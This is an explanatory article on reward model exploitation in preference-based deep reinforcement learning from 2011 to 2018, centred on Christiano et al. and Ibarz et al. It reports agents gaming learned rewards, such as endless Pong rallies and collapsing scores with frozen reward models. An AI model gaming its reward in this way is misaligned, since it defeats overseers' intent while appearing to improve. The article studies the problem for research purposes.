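# Reward model exploitation in preference-based deep reinforcement learning before language models

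## How did agents learn from comparisons of video clips?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as the current screen of a video game, and takes an action, such as moving a paddle up. It then receives a number called the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, in effect a long formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The training algorithm changes the weights to increase the total reward over time. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, and the reward for a good action may come much later, so agents need a lot of practice, which can mean thousands of hours of play for an Atari game.

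By the mid-2010s, deep reinforcement learning worked well on tasks with a ready-made reward, such as the score in an Atari game. Most tasks don't have one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Someone would have to write a formula that calculates from the robot's sensors how well the egg is going, and a slightly wrong formula can reward behaviour that nobody wanted. The researchers, from the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind, instead showed people pairs of clips, each a second or two of the agent's behaviour, and asked which was better. Each answer is a preference label. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from these labels to predict how good a piece of behaviour is. The agent trains on this prediction, called the learned reward, in place of a score.

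Training pushes the policy towards whatever raises the learned reward. The agent gets better at the task as long as the reward model agrees with people's judgements, but where they differ, it can earn a high learned reward while doing the task badly. Reward model exploitation is behaviour that raises the learned reward while the true reward stalls or falls. The true reward is the score, often the game's own, that researchers use to judge the agent and that the agent does not see in training. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's public account of the project, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) used the broader term "reward hacking". They explained that the agent keeps exploring, so the reward model has to score situations that no person has judged. It scores some of them too high, and the agent learns to seek out those situations.

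### Earlier work with rankings

Agents had learned from rankings before 2017. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), a simulated robot demonstrated a policy, an expert ranked it against earlier ones, and a program fitted a scoring formula to the rankings and used it to search for the next policy to demonstrate. In a maze, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the search relied on the expert's rankings alone. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) chose the demonstrations more carefully and needed about 15 rankings on each of two small problems: a car that has to rock its way out of a valley and a simulated course of cancer treatment. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had the expert compare two short runs from the same starting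 point, usually ten time steps long, instead of whole demonstrations. They assumed that the expert had a target policy in mind, kept a probability distribution over what it might be, and asked about cases where two policies drawn from that distribution behaved differently. In all three papers, the expert was simulated by a program.

Christiano and colleagues describe these predecessors as relying on hand-coded features, meaning a short list of measurements that a researcher chose as relevant. This is fair for Wilson and colleagues, whose policies used quantities such as a car's position and speed. It is not quite right for Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, whose program automatically grouped the robot's raw sensor and motor readings into clusters and described each demonstration by the share of time spent in each cluster. Their scoring formula was still only a weighted sum of those shares, and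 a cluster that no ranked demonstration had visited got a weight of zero, so new behaviour earned no credit until an expert had seen it.

The closest thing to a warning came from robotics. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) taught a robot hand to grasp a box. A person rated some of the grasps on a numerical scale, and a statistical model predicted ratings from the forces at the fingertips. They pointed out that rating only the untrained robot's grasps would not be enough, since hardly any of those grasps are good, so the policy and the reward model had to develop together. They also wrote that they were "only able to predict correct rewards within observed regions", so they preferred a training method that limits how far each update moves the policy. Their model estimated its own uncertainty, and high uncertainty triggered a request for a rating. When a thumb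 joint broke in one trial and the robot had to find a different grasp, the number of requests jumped.

### Three processes at once

The 2017 algorithm kept this loop and used deep networks in both halves. It consists of three processes that run asynchronously, meaning none waits for the others to finish.

One process trains the policy. The agent acts, the reward model scores each time step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total score. Christiano and colleagues used A2C for Atari and TRPO for simulated robots. Both are policy gradient methods, which make small changes to the policy's weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The researchers chose them because the reward model keeps changing during training, and policy gradient methods had worked with changing rewards before.

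Another process collects labels by cutting clips out of the agent's recent behaviour (1.5 seconds for the robots, 1.7 for Atari) and showing them to a person side by side. The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The system records a tie as half a vote for each clip and discards a "can't tell". Most of the labellers were contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm, who took three to five seconds per pair. They worked from short instructions. For the one-legged Hopper robot, they were to judge first by the body's movement to the right, and to use height to break ties. Labellers of Atari games first had to play the game themselves for five minutes, and were told to judge only what happened in the clip, not how the agent had got there.

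The remaining process refits the reward model to the labels gathered so far and sends the updated weights to the process that trains the policy. Labels were collected fastest at the start. The robot experiments took a quarter of their comparisons from an untrained policy with random weights, then let the labelling rate fall to half its initial value by two million time steps. The Atari experiments began with 500 comparisons of random play and trained the reward model on them before the agent started to learn, because a policy that trains on an untrained reward model may learn bad behaviour that it never unlearns. The schedule is a compromise between early labels, which give the agent a sensible goal, and later ones, which cover behaviour that did not exist when training began. Collecting labels on the current policy's behaviour during training is called online labelling, and the agents did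 much worse without it.

### Fitting the reward model

The reward model for Atari was small and started from random weights. Its input was the last four frames of the game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. The frames passed through four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to detect local patterns. Each had 16 filters. A layer of 64 units followed, then a single output that gave the reward for that moment. These dimensions give roughly 65,000 weights, assuming no padding at the image edges, which is tiny even by the standards of the time. For the robots, two layers of 64 units were enough. The researchers covered the score display with a black rectangle because the reward model could otherwise have learned to read the score off the screen. What it learned about Breakout or Pong therefore came from a few thousand labels and whatever its architecture made easy to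 learn.

A label does not contain a reward. It only records which clip won, and the step from one to the other uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let *S*₁ be the sum of the learned reward over all time steps of clip 1, and *S*₂ the same for clip 2. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

$$P_1 = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}}$$

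The formula works like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. If the reward model gives clip 1 a total of 2 and clip 2 a total of 1, the predicted probability that a person picks clip 1 is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73.

Christiano and colleagues corrected the formula for human error by assuming that one answer in ten is random. Without this correction, a large enough gap in predicted reward makes the "wrong" answer practically impossible, but contractors sometimes press the wrong key even in obvious cases. The corrected probability is 0.9 times the original plus 0.1 times one half, so 0.73 becomes 0.71.

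Training then adjusts the network's weights to make the actual labels as probable as possible. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss, summed over every pair in the database:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left( \mu_1 \log P_1 + \mu_2 \log P_2 \right)$$

Here *P*₂ is the probability of the opposite preference, 1 − *P*₁, and *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ record the label. They are 1 and 0 if the person chose clip 1, 0 and 1 if the person chose clip 2, and one half each for a tie. In the example, a label for clip 1 adds 0.35 to the loss and a label for clip 2 adds 1.23. In the second case, the optimiser lowers the rewards along clip 1 and raises them along clip 2. The correction for random answers matters most when a label contradicts a confident prediction. If the totals differ by 10 and the person picks the lower one, the plain formula adds 10 to the loss for that single label, and a few such mistakes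 could distort the whole model. With the correction, the label adds about 3, and it never adds more than that however wide the gap.

The researchers trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the labels. They drew the samples with replacement, so some labels appeared more than once in a sample and others not at all. The learned reward was the average of the three models' outputs after each was rescaled to a common range. The researchers also held back part of the data to check each model for overfitting, which means memorising the training labels instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. When the check showed overfitting, they strengthened a penalty on large weights.

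The system also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show people. For every pair that went to a person, it drew ten candidate pairs and had each of the three networks predict the winner. It kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most, since a label would help settle the disagreement. A pair for which the networks put the left clip's chance of winning at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would be chosen over one for which all three put it at 0.7. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. It also can't detect errors that all three networks share, which can arise because they have the same architecture and overlapping data.

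### What the labels leave open

Dividing the top and bottom of the Bradley-Terry formula by the top gives an equivalent form:

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)}}$$

The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. Totals of 2 and 1 give 0.73, and so do 102 and 101, or −5 and −6. Since both clips in a pair have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every time step changes neither the predictions nor the loss, so no number of labels can reveal that constant. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the learned reward to an average of zero, and they also set its scale by convention.

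The missing constant is mostly harmless as long as the agent cannot change how long an episode lasts. If it can, a constant bonus per step encourages it to prolong the episode, while a constant penalty encourages it to finish quickly. The researchers had already removed variable-length episodes from their tasks for another reason. Ending an episode when the robot falls over gives the agent a clue that falling matters, and they wanted it to learn that from the labels alone.

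Each label constrains only the total reward predicted for a clip. The loss is the same whether the network predicts one large reward in a 25-step clip or 25 small ones that add up to the same total. The network has to learn which moments matter from comparisons of many clips with overlapping content.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much comparisons could reveal in an idealised case with unlimited data. If people err exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, and compare stretches of behaviour of every length down to a single step, their answers determine the reward of every step that can occur. People who never err would reveal only which of two clips is better, because the size of the gap between the clips is inferred from how often answers to the same question differ.

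A real database of labels is finite, so it can leave some behaviours out. Suppose it contains comparisons among three kinds of behaviour, A, B and C, but none involving a fourth, D. The loss then has no term for D, so D's reward does not affect the fit. In a simple table of rewards, D would keep its initial value, and in the formula of Akrour and colleagues it would get no credit. But a neural network computes D's reward with the same weights it uses for A, B and C, so every adjustment made to fit those three also raises or lowers D's reward. This extrapolation is usually helpful, because it lets a few thousand labels guide an agent through millions of frames, but nobody checks the rewards it produces.

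Skalse and colleagues point out that if a new environment can produce situations very different from those in the old one, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to fill gaps in one way rather than another. They were discussing transfer between environments, but a policy that has moved on to behaviour outside the labelled clips is in much the same position, even in the same game. The errors do not average out, because training steers the agent towards D if the reward model scores it too high, whereas scoring D too low does little except keep the agent away.

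### Tasks, budgets and the backflip

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on eight simulated robotics tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and on seven Atari games. The robotics tasks ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to making a four-legged "ant" walk. Each robotics task got 700 human labels and each game got 5,500, which took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task or game. For comparison, they also ran the method with a synthetic oracle, a program that labels clips by comparing their true reward, and ran ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

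On the robotics tasks, 700 labels were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning, though training was less stable. The Atari results were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels outperformed one trained on the actual score. The score-trained agent seldom overtook a car by chance and so had little to learn from, while labellers gave credit for getting near one. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to understand. Each human-label result comes from a single training run, while the comparison curves average three or five runs, so the human-label results may overstate or understate how well the method works.

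People saw very little of the agents' behaviour: under 1% of interactions with the environment by Christiano and colleagues' estimate, and around 0.1% by Leike and colleagues'. A rough check for Atari gives at most about 0.5%, since 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover 275,000 of the 50 million time steps in a training run. For the rest, the agent relied on the reward model's predictions alone. Money was no longer the main obstacle to showing people more, at least at this scale. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25.

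The researchers used tasks with a known score as a test bed, but the more interesting demonstrations were of behaviour for which no score existed. The best known is a backflip by the Hopper robot, which is little more than a jointed leg. It took about 900 labels, which the researchers supplied themselves in less than an hour, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The agent learned to flip, land upright and repeat. The OpenAI researchers also took two hours to write a reward formula by hand, which multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with, among other things, the robot's height. The robot trained on this formula also flipped, but less elegantly. The researchers used 800 labels to teach Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach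 an Enduro car to keep level with the traffic instead of passing it.

A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define, so it demonstrates the method well. However, the task has no independent score to compare with the learned reward. The researchers could see on video that the robot was flipping, but they had no other check for tasks like this.

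## How could researchers tell that a learned reward was being exploited?

Atari games have a built-in score, unlike tasks such as a backflip, so researchers can train an agent on a learned reward without using the score and check afterwards how well it played. When the agent exploits the learned reward, that reward keeps rising during training while the game score stalls or drops.

A low score is harder to interpret when the labels come from people, because their idea of good play may differ from what the game rewards. An agent could score badly while doing exactly what its labellers wanted. In many of their runs, Christiano and colleagues therefore replaced the people with the synthetic oracle, which picks whichever clip has the higher total true reward. The agent never sees the score, but the score determines every label and the final grade. Any gap between the learned reward and the score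 must then have arisen during learning, rather than from a difference of opinion about the game.

The oracle also made it practical to repeat experiments. The main follow-up study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), came from DeepMind and OpenAI a year later. The researchers trained agents on nine games with up to 6,800 labels per run. They estimated that a person labels about 750 pairs an hour, so a full run would need about nine hours of labelling. Three full runs on each game would have taken about 245 hours, and the researchers also compared several training methods and label budgets. They used the oracle instead for most of their runs.

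Several of the same researchers used a similar separation in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments. The agent observes its reward but never the "performance function" used to grade it, which may differ from the reward.

### Keeping the score away from the agent

The method works only if the agent gets information about the score solely from the labels. Christiano and colleagues therefore covered the score display with a black rectangle. They also covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, where a faster car earns points more quickly.

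The end of a game, like the end of an episode when a robot falls over, is a subtler clue. The researchers withheld the signals for a lost life and for the end of a game, so the agent experienced one continuous game even though the real one kept restarting. This created a new problem, because the oracle's preferences are based on points and dying often doesn't reduce the score. In every game except Pong, the researchers therefore added a penalty for the end of a game to the oracle's reward. For the simulated robots, they added a penalty to that reward for leaving the permitted range of positions, for example by falling over.

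The standard reward for the simulated robots penalizes large torques, the turning forces at the joints. The researchers removed this penalty to make the oracle more like a human viewer, who cannot see torques in a video.

The oracle recorded a tie when two clips had earned the same reward. Ties were fairly common in games where points are rare, since both clips often contained none. Christiano and colleagues report that ties never made up a large majority of their data and still gave the reward model useful information, because a tie between two clips without points indicates that neither behaviour is worth more than the other.

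Ibarz and colleagues took most of the same precautions and found by accident that these were delicate. Their agents learned partly from recordings of an expert player, and at one point the black rectangle was in a slightly different place in the recordings than in the agents' own frames. In the games that relied most on the recordings, the agents' scores fell to zero.

### How people compared with the oracle

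Results with an oracle are only informative about human feedback if the two lead to similar agents. On the robotics tasks in 2017, they mostly did. Human labels were between half as useful as oracle labels and equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was the four-legged Ant, which learned markedly better from people. Contractors had instructions to look first at whether the robot was standing upright, and only then at its speed. The true reward also included a simple hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful to the agent than the contractors' judgements.

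On most Atari games, human labels worked as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the shortfall: contractors made mistakes, applied different standards when labelling the same run, and worked at uneven speeds, so many labels could come from one narrow phase of the agent's development.

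In Enduro, human labels worked better than the oracle's because people gave credit for getting close to another car and the oracle did not. Rewarding progress before the goal is reached is called reward shaping. A comparison in Ibarz and colleagues' appendix suggests that the oracle was only part of the problem, and that its labels were good enough for an agent that could find its way to the first few points. The 2017 method scored 0 with 5,500 labels, while their own agent scored 1,600 with 6,800 labels and no expert recordings. Their agent used DQN, a different reinforcement learning algorithm, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring.

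This fits the 2018 results with human labels, in which people no longer had an advantage in Enduro. Ibarz and colleagues found that human labels gave better results than the oracle's only in Beamrider. The two gave similar results in most games, but human labels were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game with very few rewards.

These comparisons are rough because the human results from both 2017 and 2018 come from single runs, and because the two kinds of labels arrived on different schedules. The oracle labelled new clips after every 100,000 steps of training, while the contractors labelled them about every six hours, by which time the agent had gone through about twelve of those 100,000-step rounds. Part of the gap may therefore be due to late labels rather than bad ones.

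### Four explanations for a low score

Ibarz and colleagues list four reasons an agent trained on a learned reward might play badly. Only two can apply when the labels come from the oracle, so comparing oracle and human runs helps narrow down the cause.

| Possible cause | Can it occur with oracle labels? | How Ibarz and colleagues investigated it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reward model fits the labels poorly | Yes | Compared its loss with the lowest possible loss, and its rewards with the game's |
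| The agent fails to maximise the learned reward | Yes | By elimination, where the reward model looked sound |
| The labels contain mistakes | No | Added random mistakes to the oracle's labels |
| The labeller wants something other than a high score | No | Compared reward models trained on human and on oracle labels |

The first check has to account for ties, because the lowest possible loss depends on the share of labels that are ties. For a tie, the best prediction is 50:50, which still gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If half of all labels are ties, the average loss can't fall below about 0.35. The loss came fairly close to the lower bound in Beamrider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but was 50 to 100% above it in Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest.

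The reward model's loss was a poor guide to how well an agent would play. Enduro had the worst ratio of loss to lower bound, at more than four times the bound, yet the agent drove well. Points in Enduro accumulate continuously, so two almost identical clips can differ by a single point, and the oracle then prefers one where a person would call a tie. The reward model failed to predict many of these close comparisons, but it learned that crashes are bad, which was enough for the agent to drive well. The lower bound is also close to zero in a game with few ties, so even a small loss can give a high ratio.

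The researchers studied the effect of mistakes by making the oracle give wrong answers at various rates. The contractors' error rate was between 5 and 10%. That much noise made little difference in most games but badly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, so it explains part of the poor result with human feedback there. It does not explain the results with human feedback in Breakout and Pong, where the contractors' attempts to encourage useful habits had taught the reward model a different goal from the game's.

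Reward model exploitation doesn't clearly belong under any of the four causes. An exploited reward model may fit its labels well, and the agent does maximise the learned reward. The model's errors are in behaviour that no label covers. One could count this as a poor fit, which is the first cause, but then a low loss on the labelled clips can't rule that cause out.

### Plotting the learned reward against the true reward

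Ibarz and colleagues tested the reward model more directly. They froze the policy and the reward model at the end of a successful run and let the agent play. They then split its play into segments of equal length and plotted each segment's total learned reward against its total true reward. If the reward model is perfect, the points form a straight line. The line can have any upward slope and any intercept, because preference labels don't determine the scale or zero point of the learned reward.

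They made each plot twice, once with stretches of 25 steps, the length of a clip, and once with stretches of 1,000 steps, a little over a minute of play. With oracle labels, the dots lay reasonably close to a line in most games, and closer over 1,000 steps than over 25. In Q\*bert, the player earns points by changing the colour of tiles. Over 25 steps, the reward model trained on human labels did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two. This hardly mattered over 1,000 steps, where the rewards learned from human and oracle labels both followed the score well. Hero showed a similar pattern. In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, the reward learned from human labels did not follow the score even over 1,000 steps.

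The learned reward seems to match the score better over longer stretches partly because they hide errors of timing. Suppose a reward model gives credit half a second before the agent earns its points. A cut between short stretches will sometimes separate the credit from the points, which scatters the dots. In long stretches, both almost always fall in the same stretch. But the agent collects its reward step by step, so it may be able to collect the early credit, back away and approach again without ever earning the points. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that the learned reward was exploitable in some games because it matched the true reward only coarsely over short intervals.

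The plots are also a favourable sample, because they show a successful policy's behaviour scored by the reward model that developed alongside it. For the oracle, the researchers picked the best of their three runs. A straight line is good evidence that the reward model scores this policy's behaviour accurately. It is little evidence of how the model would score a policy that plays differently, and exploitation tends to begin with such policies.

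### What the oracle leaves out

A label from the oracle records which clip earned more, but not how much more. Ibarz and colleagues point out that 10 points against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. Because the oracle never errs, its error rate can't indicate the size of a gap, and the reward model has to infer sizes from chains of comparisons. If a clip with one large reward beats a clip with four small ones, the large reward must be worth more than the four small ones combined, but such a pair has to be among the few thousand that get a label. Ordinary Atari training at the time often discarded sizes too, since it was standard to clip every reward to between −1 and 1.

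Ties become a problem when rewards are very rare. In Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, a large share of the pairs contained no points in either clip, so many of the labels gave no information beyond the lack of points. A person could have preferred the clip in which the agent was heading somewhere promising, but the oracle could only label the pair a tie.

Human labels can differ from an oracle's for reasons other than rare rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. An oracle would pick the first clip, which has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would pick the second. In a simple grid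 world, Knox and colleagues found that how far each clip departed from the best possible decisions predicted people's choices better than its total reward did. The contractors in 2017 were told to judge only what happened in the clip, as an oracle does, which probably made their labels more like the oracle's.

Later work found the disagreement in harder tasks too. For *Preference Transformer* (2023), researchers labelled clips themselves and compared their labels with an oracle's. The two often differed. For instance, a person could see that a robot in a maze was walking in the right direction, but the oracle could not detect this. Two older kinds of reward model did better on some easy tasks with the oracle's labels than with human ones, so a test with an oracle alone would have overrated them. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*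 (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) still calls it common practice to test preference-based methods on labels computed from the true reward.

An oracle also can't be misled by a bad camera angle or a deceptive appearance, because it reads the reward directly from the simulator. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) lists three ways in which oracle labels differ from human ones: the form of the feedback, the share of the data that can be labelled, and noise. Simulated teachers, such as those in *RIME* (2024), reproduce some human weaknesses by skipping queries, giving more weight to the end of a clip or flipping a share of the labels. But random errors are a poor substitute for a person who is consistently fooled by the same behaviour, because an agent can learn that behaviour. Experiments with an ordinary oracle can show an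 agent exploiting the reward model, but they can't show it fooling the labeller.

### Seaquest and the limits of the score

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface before the air runs out. None of Ibarz and colleagues' agents learned to surface, whichever training method they used. With the full set of oracle labels, expert recordings and extra labels generated from those recordings, the agent scored about 500 points. The same algorithm trained on the game's actual score reached 12,400, and the human expert averaged about 74,000.

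Ibarz and colleagues traced the failure to their own precautions. Because the agent experienced one continuous game, running out of air brought only the small penalty they had added. Staying underwater gave it more time to shoot, and the extra points outweighed the penalty. The labels made the failure worse because they did not show how much larger the reward for surfacing with divers was than the reward for shooting enemies. According to *Graying the black box* (2016), a rescued diver can be worth up to 1,000 points and an enemy at most 90, but the game awards points for divers only when the submarine surfaces with six of them.

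The reward model may have been only a small part of the cause when an agent suffocated while shooting fish, even though the behaviour looks like clear exploitation. The true reward, as the researchers had adapted it for the oracle, favoured staying underwater, which made it a poor proxy for good play in this game.

Agents trained on a game's own reward can have the same flaw. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) examined a Seaquest agent trained this way. They generated artificial screens on which the agent would value a given action highly. Whichever action they chose, many of the screens showed an almost empty air supply, when the only sensible action was to go up. When they watched the agent play, it mostly died of suffocation. The agent in *Graying the black box*, also trained on the game's reward, did go up for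 air, but it never collected more than two divers. A low score in Seaquest is therefore weak evidence about the reward model unless the learned reward was rising at the same time.

Comparing the agent with one trained on the game score can also hide such a failure if both score poorly. Christiano and colleagues reported that their Seaquest agent, trained with oracle labels, eventually came close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning. According to Ibarz and colleagues, that agent scored about 1,200, a tenth of what their own algorithm achieved when trained on the true reward.

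Language models have no hidden game score that can label training pairs and grade results, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model for both in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) still use this method in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, it can't measure the gap between the gold model's labels and what people want.

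## What happened when the reward model was frozen?

In a normal run, labels on the agent's latest behaviour kept arriving until training ended. Two experiments removed these ongoing labels. Christiano and colleagues collected every label before the agent had learned anything. Ibarz and colleagues let a run finish with its full set of labels, froze the resulting reward model and trained a new agent on it. Both teams used the synthetic oracle, so careless labelling can't explain what went wrong.

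### All the labels at the start

In the 2017 experiment, the researchers removed online labelling. This was one of a series of tests in which they removed parts of their method, such as the ensemble or the penalty on large weights, to find out which mattered. The agents got about as many labels as usual (700 for each robotics task, and 5,000 instead of 5,500 for each Atari game), but all of them came at the beginning. All the labelled behaviour apparently came from the untrained policy, which normally supplied only the first batch. This froze the set of labels rather than the reward model, but further training on the same labels can't add information about new behaviour.

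The researchers averaged five runs for each robotics task and three for each Atari game. They published the results as learning curves without printed scores and described this version's performance only as poor. The only task they discussed was Pong, a simple tennis game in which the first side to reach 21 points wins. In some runs, the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies repeated the same sequence of events indefinitely.

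Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. This could lead to endless rallies if, for example, the model had learned to give −1 for a lost point but 0 for a scored one. These numbers are hypothetical, since the researchers did not publish the learned rewards.

| Result | True reward | Learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent wins 21–10 | +11 | −10 |
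| The agent wins 21–0 | +21 | 0 |
| Endless rally | 0 | 0 |
| The agent loses 10–21 | −11 | −21 |

The learned reward penalises lost points but gives nothing for points won. A win in which the agent loses some points therefore scores lower than an endless rally, and a perfect win scores the same as one. This gives the agent no reason to take risks. If a sharp return wins the point four times out of five and loses it otherwise, its true value is 0.8 − 0.2, or +0.6, but its learned value is −0.2. A safe return has a learned value of 0, so training favours it.

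A reward model could easily miss the value of scoring if all its labels came from an untrained agent, which loses almost every point. The 5,000 labels cover 10,000 clips. If half of those clips include the end of a point, and the agent wins one point in fifty, about 100 clips show it scoring and about 4,900 show it losing a point. The model could ignore scoring and still predict nearly all the labels.

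In DeepMind's public account of the project, Leike and colleagues describe the result a little differently, saying the agent had found that hitting the ball back and forth was better than winning or losing a point. If so, the reward model must have scored a won point below a continuing rally, instead of merely failing to reward it. This is also plausible, because the ball leaves the screen whoever scores, and a network trained mostly on lost points could learn that a missing ball is bad. At least the agent wasn't stalling to avoid a penalty for the end of the game, because Pong was the only game in which the oracle's reward had no such penalty.

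In either version, the agent had learned something useful, since an untrained agent loses by about 20 points and one that rallies forever loses none. The agent's true reward rose substantially, then stalled halfway to a good result.

### How a better policy leaves its labels behind

Christiano and colleagues trace the problem to the "nonstationarity of the occupancy distribution", meaning that the share of time a policy spends in each situation changes whenever the policy does. A beginner at Pong mostly misses the ball, while a good player spends most of the time in rallies and regularly scores. The agent's own progress therefore causes distribution shift, as its play looks less and less like the clips from the start of training.

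The researchers expected the agent's behaviour to shift somewhat even in normal runs. On Atari, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that labels on new behaviour would carry enough weight once the total grew large. When all the labels came from the start of training, none covered the agent's later behaviour.

Distribution shift is a familiar problem in machine learning because most models make meaningful predictions only on inputs similar to their training data. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argue in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that a reward model must still accurately score behaviour the agent has never tried, so that the agent explores what is promising and avoids what is harmful.

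Breakout shows how difficult this is for a reward model. The player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and a very effective strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball breaks bricks from behind. The expert recordings that Ibarz and colleagues used did not include this strategy, and their agents' scores depended heavily on whether the agent discovered it. When an agent first gets the ball behind the wall, the reward model has to score screens unlike those it has labels for. If it scores them too low, the agent may abandon the strategy.

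The policy network also encounters unfamiliar screens. Leike and colleagues considered this less serious, because further training can sometimes restore a policy as long as the reward model is still sound. The reward model has no equivalent fallback if labelling has stopped. They knew of no principled solution. As stopgaps, they suggested detecting unfamiliar inputs and passing them to a person, or training on a wide enough range of situations to cover all the relevant cases.

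Some simple algebra shows how distribution shift can make the learned reward rise while the true reward falls. Let *d*(*s*) be the share of time that the policy spends in situation *s*. Let *e*(*s*) be the reward model's error in that situation, meaning the learned reward minus the true reward, with both on the same scale. Then

$$\text{average learned reward} = \text{average true reward} + \sum_s d(s)\,e(s)$$

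With a frozen reward model, training changes the shares *d*(*s*) but not the errors *e*(*s*). Suppose the model overrates one situation by 1, and this situation makes up 0.1% of the labelled behaviour. This error raises the average learned reward by 0.001, too little to notice. If the policy later spends half its time in that situation, the error raises the average by 0.5. The true reward could meanwhile drop by 0.3, and the learned reward would still go up by about 0.2. The training algorithm receives only the learned reward, so it treats the change as an improvement.

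### A finished reward model and a new agent

The reward model in the Pong example had few chances to learn about good play, but Ibarz and colleagues tested models that had many more. For each of their nine games, they froze the reward model from the most successful run with the full set of labels. This model had learned from labels on every stage of that run. They then used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play. The labelled clips add up to a little over six hours.

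The new agents did not do significantly better than agents trained with online labelling in any of the nine games, even though they had a finished reward model from the first step. The original agents had to learn from a model that was poor at first and kept changing. The comparison also favoured the frozen models, since each came from the best run of its kind, while the scores for online labelling were averages over three runs. The researchers concluded that there is nothing inherently wrong with training the agent and the reward model together.

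In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. The researchers plotted one training run for each game, and in all three the learned reward climbs dramatically while the game score plummets. The paper shows the final scores with frozen models only as bars in a chart, but it prints the scores that agents reached in these games with online labelling, which give a rough idea of how far the scores could fall.

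| Game | Agent with online labelling | Agent trained on the game's own reward | Human expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,200 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,400 |

The most striking case is Private Eye, where agents trained on the learned reward had outscored those trained on the game's own reward. The frozen model came from the best of the learned-reward runs, but a new agent still learned to exploit it.

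The usual checks would not have given much warning. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the reward model fitted its labels about as well as any model could. The plots of learned against true reward also looked reasonable. They probably show the same models that failed once frozen, but they cover only the original agent's play, and the new agent could play differently.

The new agents probably also learned from the expert recordings. The paper doesn't state this explicitly, but its agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye on preference labels alone, and a score has to be reasonably high before it can fall sharply. If they did learn from the recordings, the result is more worrying, because the training method permanently keeps the expert's moves in the agent's memory and includes a term that favours them over other moves. The reward from exploiting the reward model's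 flaws would have outweighed that term.

Without the game score, it would have been hard to tell that anything was wrong, because a breakthrough would also make the learned reward rise steeply. Leike and colleagues, who reproduce one of these plots, compare the problem to a famous move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in 2016. No human would have recommended the move, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. A method that suppressed everything unexpected would have suppressed that move too. Leike and colleagues write that improving the reward model could in principle solve the problem. They considered whether this would work in practice one of the biggest open questions about learned rewards, and "possibly the greatest weakness" of the approach.

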